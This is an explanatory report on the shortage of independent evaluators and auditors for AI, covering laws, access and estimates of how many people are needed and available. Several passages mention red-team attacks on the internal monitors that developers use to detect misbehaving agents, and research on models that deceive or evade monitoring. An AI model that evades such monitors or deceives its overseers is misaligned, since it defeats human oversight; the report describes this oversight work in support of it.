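# The limited capacity for independent scrutiny of AI

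## What outside scrutiny of AI is, and what limits it

External scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by people who do not work for that company. University researchers study how platforms' algorithms spread harmful material, testing organisations check new models for dangerous abilities, and journalists and campaign groups record how products affect their users. The European Union and several US states now have laws that include such checks. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, have promised to give outside evaluators access close to that of their own employees. All of this depends on having people with the skills and time to do the work.

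A developer's own staff usually check a system first, and they have the advantage of knowing the system and being able to see all of it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones and suitable for many companies, but unlikely to be enough. People who evaluate their employer's product may be more lenient than outsiders, and their findings often stay private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also point to a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough gains from releasing it early, and safety teams can come under pressure to approve the release.

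A company can also hire outsiders, whose independence depends largely on the contract. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual terms. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a customer (or someone the customer hires) conducts a second-party audit of a supplier, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues call people "external" only if they have no job at the company and no contract with it, so a third-party audit by a consultant the company pays is not external in their sense. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned such an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment but did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models, and HireVue made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the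 results. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has to do little afterwards.

Regulators, universities, newsrooms and civil-society groups answer to someone other than the company, and they have produced some of the best-known findings about AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body, tested commercial face-recognition software for years without measuring whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this only after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an outside audit of such products. The institute then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It had been independent of the vendors throughout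 but had not looked for these differences, which is a reason to want many outsiders with different concerns rather than one designated tester.

### Three channels

Outsiders reach AI systems by three main routes: access to company data for research, audits and model evaluations, and public-interest monitoring.

Researchers who study online platforms need data that only the platforms hold. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that companies shared much of it for free until Twitter, now X, ended free academic access in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a legal right to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). A national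 authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, approves the researchers and passes on their requests. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU, and the category now includes ChatGPT. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the act has no class for large AI services.

The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes the effort one team made to get data from TikTok. The researchers filed their request on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened, and two of them had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. About 80 working days later, the request was rejected on five of seven counts, including that they had not proved they qualified as vetted researchers.

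Audits and model evaluations examine an AI system or its developer's practices. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring some property of a model or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming whether a claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Most third-party evaluators work from outside, by sending queries to a model and reading its answers. In March 2026, however, one staff member of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

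Public-interest monitoring means watching products in use, over time, on behalf of the public rather than the company. For example, Facebook had said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but Raji and colleagues report that it took repeated outside audits to show that the discrimination continued. Databases that collect reports of AI failures extend this monitoring to chatbots and other general-purpose systems.

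### What the work requires

Skilled people are probably the scarcest input. An audit of a frontier developer may need specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biological weapons on one team, and many of these specialists already work for the companies that need auditing. Anthropic told the US government that the talent for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was inside private AI labs. Monitoring groups need fewer specialist skills but a lot of patience. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Anyone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

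Access differs between the channels. Academic researchers under the EU law need an authority's approval and must show they can keep the data secure. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation, and at the end of 2025 most of them saw no more of a model than an ordinary customer does, according to Brundage and colleagues. Monitoring groups can begin without permission, though a company can shut them out with a paywall or a change in its terms of service. Deeper access also requires safeguards against leaks, and the staff time needed to set them up can limit how much access outsiders get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists this constraint alongside the security risk itself.

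Testing a large model or analysing a large dataset takes computing power, and the biggest companies and a few elite universities hold most of it. Access is most limited in poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

Legal protection matters most to people who work without the company's consent. Facebook's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Evaluators who probe a chatbot for dangerous answers risk losing their accounts, since the probing can look like misuse. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year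 where the policy specialist Harley Geiger said the law already makes room for testing software security but needs to cover research into bias or harmful outputs explicitly. Formal auditors are at risk too, because they are small compared with their clients and one lawsuit over an honest but damaging report could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where a check would be most useful, and they propose a legal "safe harbour" for work done in good faith.

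Outside scrutiny is also limited by money. Estimates of what an audit costs vary widely. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that one could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another respondent considered the cost small compared with that of developing the system. Auditors can charge a client, but the client is often the company being audited, which threatens their independence. University teams and monitoring groups normally have no client and must find grants.

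### How the shortage came to notice

The argument that there would be too little outside scrutiny goes back to *Outsider Oversight*. In 2022, lawmakers in Europe and the United States were drafting rules on algorithmic audits, and Raji and colleagues objected that most of the drafts left the work to company staff. Where the drafts provided for outsiders, they named only regulators or academics. Regulators were short of staff, and one bill in Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to make up for this. Raji and colleagues called the problem a capacity gap and drew on other industries for solutions. They argued that public-interest groups, law firms and journalists should be able to qualify as auditors. They favoured accreditation by a professional body over state licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of a service. They also suggested that a national incident-reporting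 system could direct scarce auditors to the products that attracted the most complaints.

Two years later the US government reached much the same conclusion. NTIA, which had asked the public how to hold AI systems to account, cited *Outsider Oversight* in its March 2024 report and wrote that "the supply of capable evaluators trails the pace of AI innovation." In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), another chapter of the report, it listed what respondents had found lacking: an adequate workforce, access to data and computing power, funding, and settled standards. The agency favoured federal help with all of these, from research grants and prizes to direct hiring, and wanted the government to be able to run evaluations itself. It also warned that overly strict credentials for evaluators would shrink the pool further. Its head, Alan Davidson, said that a working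 audit system could take years to build and would need a "workforce of AI auditors", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

Since then there have been laws, pilot projects and public promises, but the underlying situation has changed less. In November 2026, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation still relied on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and that evaluators were getting very short deadlines.

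### Capacity, and the right to inspect

Estimating the size of the shortage requires deciding what to count. A workable definition of capacity is the amount of scrutiny that people can finish in a given time at a given quality. The definition draws on a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who want funders to pay for regular public estimates of audit capacity, including future supply "at a given quality".

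The number of organisations is a poor measure of the capacity for outside scrutiny. METR's work at Anthropic took three person-weeks and covered part of one company's monitoring. Ten organisations that each employ one person able to do such work have roughly the same capacity as one organisation that employs ten, and a hundred organisations without such a person cannot do it at all.

Taking part in an evaluation is also different from being able to carry one out. In 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Their conditions for independent evaluation include the ability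 to run and repeat tests, the freedom to judge and publish, and the means to keep going. Counting the institutes that took part does not measure any of these.

Capacity also depends on how thorough the audits are. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. Each higher level takes more time, so the same team completes fewer audits. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, so capacity at those levels is zero, however many audit firms there are. Audits also have to be repeated, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the product.

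This is why a legal right to inspect is not enough by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration has long had authority over medical devices, yet in assessing devices that use AI it has largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks. Raji and colleagues attribute this failure to limited audit capacity. A study of 205 English hospitals, which they also cite, gives some reason to doubt that the mere possibility of inspection keeps companies honest. Patients found the wards cleaner during the periods when inspections took place, even though the power to inspect existed all year.

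A related problem with the EU's data-access right is that the procedure itself takes up time. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 without obtaining any data, although a European Commission official said the process was improving. Early problems in a new system explain some of this. But when a team has to reapply, it must find time to do so, and an official must find time to read the new application.

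There is a serious case for creating such rights before there are people to use them, because demand can increase supply. NTIA thought a visible market for AI assurance would persuade students that it was a viable career. Illinois has allowed for some delay by not requiring annual audits of large developers until 2028. Brundage and colleagues also want demand to drive the market's growth, but only up to a point, because asking auditors to do the impossible encourages them to cut corners.

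## How much outside scrutiny laws and companies now call for

Illinois is so far the only US state to require the developers of the most capable AI models to hire outside auditors. California and Connecticut have passed laws that recognise or register auditors but do not require AI companies to use them. Two proposals in Congress would go further than Illinois, with assessments every six months. Several of these measures rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, developers evaluate their own models and the European Commission can check them.

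The laws mostly identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them.

| Measure | Who faces the check | Who carries it out | How often | From when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A third party that the developer hires | Every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | Enacted, mandatory |
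| California SB 813 | Companies that choose to take part | IVOs that the state designates | No set interval | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Enacted, voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | No AI company; the law regulates auditors | Registered auditors | No set interval | 1 January 2029 | Enacted; auditors must register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that choose to take part | Up to five approved IVOs | Each IVO decides, with procedures for reassessment after a material change | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Enacted pilot, voluntary |
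| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | A third party that the developer hires | Every year | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | Proposed, mandatory |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | A licensed IVO, on top of the yearly audit | At least every six months | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment | Proposed, mandatory |
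| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Licensed IVOs | Every six months | No date until Congress acts | Discussion draft, mandatory |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider; the Commission may also evaluate | No set interval | August 2025 for providers, August 2026 for the Commission's powers | In force; outside evaluation at the Commission's discretion |

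### The state laws

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI safety law, on 6 July 2026 (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the response to safety incidents and the dangers of using models inside the company. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements on the framework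 and related disclosures, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls. Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits for "catastrophic risk assessments", but the statute does not require the auditor to test a model. A company could probably pass with a weak framework, as long as the framework covered the ten topics and the company followed it.

Much of the work resembles ordinary compliance auditing, which should make auditors easier to find. However, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety, and other evaluators want the same specialists. The developer may also insist that auditors read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking. There are good security reasons for these precautions, but they will probably lengthen each audit.

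California has focused on the auditors. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. No company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer may still benefit from an audit, because if someone sues over harm from its AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

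The companion law, AB 1405, could reduce the supply of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California must register and pay an annual fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 also lets members of the public report misconduct by auditors. Registration is a lighter burden than a licensing examination, and the law exempts accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements. The effect on supply may therefore be small, but AB 1405 creates no new demand for audits.

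The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs to check AI models against standards for preventing harm. The harms include personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy, so the pilot covers much more than catastrophes. Companies that take part can use their verification as evidence when a private party sues them for injury or property damage, but not when the state takes enforcement action. The IVOs' workload will depend on how many companies think this legal benefit is worth the cost. The department must run the pilot within its available budget and evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts.

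Other states are at an earlier stage. Kalkar and colleagues list a Virginia law that commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful and an Ohio bill to create a voluntary IVO licence.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are behind both federal proposals. The earlier one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft from June. It would require large frontier developers to retain IVOs for "audits and assessments", according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues put the interval between audits at six months and add that the draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct.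 This protection would address one reason auditors might turn down risky clients.

In July the two representatives introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has two tiers. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO and, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, do so at least every six months. The revenue threshold for the lower tier is only $50 million over three years, so the bill, unlike the Illinois law, could cover a young company that spends heavily on models but has few sales.

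An IVO would have a much harder job than a compliance auditor, who checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The IVO would have to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To do that, it would have to estimate the benefits, how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. The IVO could demand unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. It would therefore need staff available between scheduled assessments.

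Federal demand for audits would not simply add to state demand. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and the summary names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targets. If Congress leaves SB 315 in place but passes a similar audit requirement, section 17 of the Illinois law may let a developer satisfy both with one audit. The state's emergency management agency would first have to designate the federal law as substantially equivalent.

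The bill's sponsors seem aware that it would create a new market. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on the IVO market and on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry. But the government would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules, and applicants would then need to submit their methods and staff qualifications for approval.

### The EU's AI Act

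Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has made providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" responsible for evaluating and adversarially testing them (Article 55). The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

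The act does not set a timetable for the Commission's evaluations, so they could add a great deal of work for outsiders or almost none. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act creates more regular demand, because it asks developers who sign it to bring in independent evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the two companies promised access that no US law yet requires. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Under the terms reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's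 own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

OpenAI made a similar commitment that month. Kalkar and colleagues say both companies promised "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. They also report that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. In their view, tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, and limits on time and information raise doubts about the quality of the work.

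These promises could require more people than the state laws do, because confirming that a company has slowed down takes continuous monitoring, while a yearly audit ends with a report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. If so, each embedded evaluator will take up the time of the developer's staff. Chiodo and other critics question whether evaluators who work beside employees can stay impartial.

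### A rough estimate of yearly demand

The yearly demand for formal assessments, in person-weeks, is the number of covered developers multiplied by the number of assessments each must undergo per year and the person-weeks each assessment takes. The weeks embedded evaluators spend inside companies add to this total. Only the frequency of assessments comes directly from the laws and bills, so the other figures must be assumed.

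The number of developers is fairly easy to bound. The low case counts only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which McDonald Hopkins names as companies that SB 315 is likely to affect. The high case assumes ten large developers, five of them very large. Congressman Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", which is consistent with this range.

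The person-weeks are much harder to estimate. METR's three person-weeks of work at Anthropic offer one point of comparison. A compliance auditor in Illinois has to cover ten framework topics. The low case allows one person-week for each topic and the high case allows three, so an audit takes 10 or 30 person-weeks. For the harder IVO assessment, the high case assumes 12 specialists working for ten weeks, or 120 person-weeks. The figure of 12 is a guess at what Chiodo's role-for-role rule might mean in practice.

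The low case reflects enacted US law in 2028 and the companies' promises. The high case assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and that the Act's audits have replaced those in Illinois. The low case has two full-time embedded evaluators at each of the two companies, and the high case has ten. A working year is 45 weeks.

| Source of demand | Low case, in person-weeks a year | High case, in person-weeks a year |
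|---|---|---|
| Compliance audits | 3 developers × 1 audit × 10 = 30 | 10 developers × 1 audit × 30 = 300 |
| IVO assessments | None | 5 developers × 2 assessments × 120 = 1,200 |
| Embedded evaluators | 2 companies × 2 people × 45 = 180 | 2 companies × 10 people × 45 = 900 |
| Total | 210, or about 5 people full-time | 2,400, or about 53 people full-time |

On these assumptions, enacted US law creates very little work. The three Illinois audits take 30 person-weeks, less than one person's working year. Almost all of the work in the low case comes from voluntary promises, which the companies could withdraw. In the high case, half comes from the IVO assessments, so demand depends heavily on whether Congress acts and how thorough an assessment has to be.

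Even 53 people, which may seem few for an industry of this size, could be hard to find because they would need to combine rare skills with independence from the companies. These totals also don't show peaks in demand. The Illinois audit duty begins on the same day in 2028 for every developer that already qualifies, and the FRONTIER Act would also set a common starting date. If ten companies all held their compliance audits in the same ten weeks, the 300 person-weeks in the high case would require 30 auditors at once, compared with about seven if the audits were spread over the year.

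The total could exceed the high case. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act describes the IVO's work as "ongoing assessment". If that meant a team of 12 at each of the five very large developers all year, IVO work would rise from 1,200 to 2,700 person-weeks and the total to 3,900, or about 87 people. Assessments could also take longer because the methods are unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), warns that it is still notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

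Demand could also turn out lower. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act covers a developer that builds a highly capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise this threshold but not lower it, so the law could cover a shrinking share of the most capable models as training becomes more efficient. One evaluation team might also combine some of its embedded work with its formal assessment.

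Neither case includes evaluations under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut, or the tests developers already commission before releasing a model. Both also leave out the time companies and regulators spend on an assessment.

### Systems already in use

The largest omission is probably AI that other organisations already use. Illinois and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress has a similar focus and would have the government act only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk. An AI system that wrongly rejects job applicants or benefit claims would fall far below that threshold.

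Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluation to cover such systems too. They argue that a finding should apply only to one version of a system, used for one purpose in one setting. The same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and only the first use might justify an outside evaluation. Evaluators would also need different skills, including knowledge of the workplace and the people the system affects. They may also need information from the model's developer, which an employer or public agency often does not have.

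If evaluation worked this way, demand would grow with the number of uses, which is very large. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Most of these uses would not need an outside evaluator, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing or existing sector rules will sometimes be enough. Two of them, Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain from a broader mandate. Sending scarce experts to the most dangerous models first may also be reasonable. But ordinary failures are already happening, and a plan for the evaluation workforce that considers only frontier developers would not cover them.

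Some laws already require audits outside frontier AI. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), points to third-party audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's age-appropriate design code. These audits draw on some of the same skills in examining algorithms and company records as frontier AI audits do.

Reviewing a small share of the systems in use would take more work than reviewing frontier developers. If regulators required outside reviews of 1,000 high-risk uses a year, and each review took three person-weeks, the total would be 3,000 person-weeks a year, which is more than the high estimate for frontier developers.

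## Who can do the work, and how many of them there are

Probably between 60 and 300 people have assessed a frontier AI model, or its developer's safety systems, with access that the public does not have. Most of them also do research or other work, so their combined assessment work is equivalent to that of perhaps 14 to 135 full-time staff. Perhaps 320 to 1,600 people have audited an AI system of any kind, but few of them could take over the work on frontier models. The ranges are wide because they rest largely on assumptions about how many people at each organisation do this work.

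### Specialist evaluators

METR, the best-known specialist evaluator, had 35 employees in the summer of 2026. The figure comes from a Business Insider article, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised on 3 August in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

Not all 35 people at METR test models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes new operations and policy staff, including a chief operating officer, as well as new researchers. METR also gave full-time posts to some contractors who already ran its computing infrastructure, so its headcount grew faster than the amount of work it could do.

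For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its closest access is at Anthropic, which said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). About a sixth of METR's staff therefore work with a single developer, at least part of the time.

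A few others have had similar access for short projects. METR's *Updates* page reports that in 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaving agents. A METR researcher had already done the same kind of work at Anthropic. Between seven and nine people in these projects have worked this closely with a developer's internal systems, depending on whether the METR researchers also belong to the team of six.

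Other specialist evaluators include Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### METR's hiring problem

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that the organisation would like to be many times larger and can raise the money, but that there are too few qualified people. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for the present staff for about four years. METR has other costs, such as computing, but it could clearly afford to hire.

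METR already offers high salaries. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists $286,000 to $503,000 for someone who runs tests on models and writes up the results. An older METR advertisement went up to $555,000. On its *Careers* page, METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies.

METR does not offer shares. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join if there were a clear system of regulation, 金融界 reports. If Painter is right, the shortage partly reflects what specialists give up by leaving a developer, and it could ease without anyone training more specialists. More money might also help if METR used it to compensate for the lack of shares. But when one evaluator hires from another, the total supply of outside scrutiny stays the same.

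METR's requirements further reduce the number of people it can hire. It is advertising for strong software engineers who can find faults in unfamiliar systems and notice small errors in long records of a model's behaviour. Technical staff have to be in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, although METR can probably sponsor visas. Applicants may go through a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR's staff have to run this process, which leaves less time for assessments in the short term.

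Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the shortage limits how many questions the team can take on, particularly about how models reason internally. Parikh would like the field to be ten times larger. METR also concedes in the advertisement that it does not yet run evaluations with the "scale, reliability, and speed" that a formal role in regulation would require.

### Government testers

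The July 2025 joint test of AI agents gives a rough idea of how many people do hands-on testing for governments. Adan and colleagues estimated how many of the resulting paper's authors came from each institute. Their estimates add up to 70 people, 54 of them at institutes that ran models themselves.

| Institute | People credited | Ran models | Designed new parts of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 | Yes | Yes |
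| Singapore | 12 | Yes, as a lead | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 11 | Yes, as a lead | Yes |
| Canada | 9 | No record | No record |
| South Korea | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Office | 4 | Yes | No record |
| Kenya | 4 | No record | Yes |
| Japan | 3 | No record | No record |

The count can overstate capacity, because an author may have spent only a few days on the project, or understate it, because an institute may employ many testers who did not work on it. The United States did not take part, so the table leaves out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

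Being listed as an author also doesn't prove that someone has had non-public access to a frontier model. In an earlier exercise on languages, the network tested two models that anyone could download. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have tested unreleased models under agreements with developers, and they probably employ most of the government staff with this kind of experience.

These testers add to outside scrutiny, but a developer cannot hire them to meet its obligations under Illinois's law. Governments are looking for the same specialists as METR. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, may need many more than the four people credited in 2025 if it regularly uses its new power to evaluate models.

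### Commercial firms, universities and civil society

The largest announced investment in outside evaluation is part of Anthropic's partnership with Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

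Together the two companies would spend $400 million a year. A quarter of that would pay about 200 people at the top of METR's advertised salary range. If the companies find that many, they could greatly increase the number of frontier evaluators, though they could also hire some of them from organisations that already do the work. Anthropic is both funder and subject, which raises a separate question about independence.

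Before the current laws and partnerships, three researchers tried to map everyone involved in auditing AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists 438 people, from 189 organisations, whose work was relevant to audits, whether or not they had carried one out. They included company staff, consultants, journalists, academics, regulators and campaigners. The researchers interviewed ten leading figures and then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations.

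Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Twelve had done so as employees of the audited company, 16 as its contractors, and 11 as third parties, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues define as people with no contract with the company. Respondents could choose several roles, and some of the 56 chose none of these three. Far more of the 152 described themselves as researchers (96) or advocates (65) than as auditors.

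The 438 are therefore people with an interest in auditing, and only a minority of them seem to have done any. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also warn that their respondents may not represent auditors as a whole. The count is old, too. It was published before ChatGPT was released, in the same year that Barnes left OpenAI to found METR.

### A narrow total and a wide one

The narrow total counts outsiders who have used non-public access to assess a frontier model or a developer's safety systems. Only the figure for METR starts from a reported headcount. The low estimate for governments combines the 11 British and four EU staff credited in the joint test with an assumed ten more at CAISI. The high estimate is based on an assumed 50 people at each of the three bodies.

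| Type of evaluator | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, counting only part of its 35 staff | 15 | 30 |
| Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Transluce and SecureBio, at 3 or 15 people each | 12 | 60 |
| UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and EU AI Office | 25 | 150 |
| Commercial firms | 5 | 30 |
| Universities and civil society | 5 | 30 |
| Total people | 62 | 300 |
| After subtracting 10% for double counting | 56 | 270 |
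| Full-time equivalent, if they spend a quarter or half of their time on assessments | 14 | 135 |

Double counting is easy in a small field. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would appear in counts of both nonprofit evaluators and academics. The 10% deduction for double counting is a guess, and it matters much less than how people divide their time.

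Research takes up a large part of that time. Between December 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied whether one AI model can catch another doing a forbidden task, and how much AI tools speed up programmers. It also expanded the set of tasks behind its best-known measure, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a human would need. The expanded set was soon almost too easy for the best models, so METR had to start designing longer tasks.

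Cutting this research would free people for assessments only briefly, because evaluators who stopped developing new tests would soon have none that were difficult for the latest models. The estimate of a quarter to a half of working time allows for this research, as well as for management, fundraising and answering requests. 金融界 mentions that governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help.

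Government staff cannot act as hired auditors for developers, and without them the narrow total falls to the equivalent of between 8 and 68 full-time people. Demand, as estimated in the previous section, is about five full-time people under enacted US law and the companies' current promises, and about 53 if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. Even the low estimate of supply covers current demand, but the FRONTIER Act would require most of the supply in the high estimate and more than six times the supply in the low one.

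Evaluators can still be overstretched now, as Barnes says METR is, because they also do voluntary work. METR, for example, tests unreleased models and reviews developers' risk reports. Staff who do this work in a given week are not free for a statutory audit.

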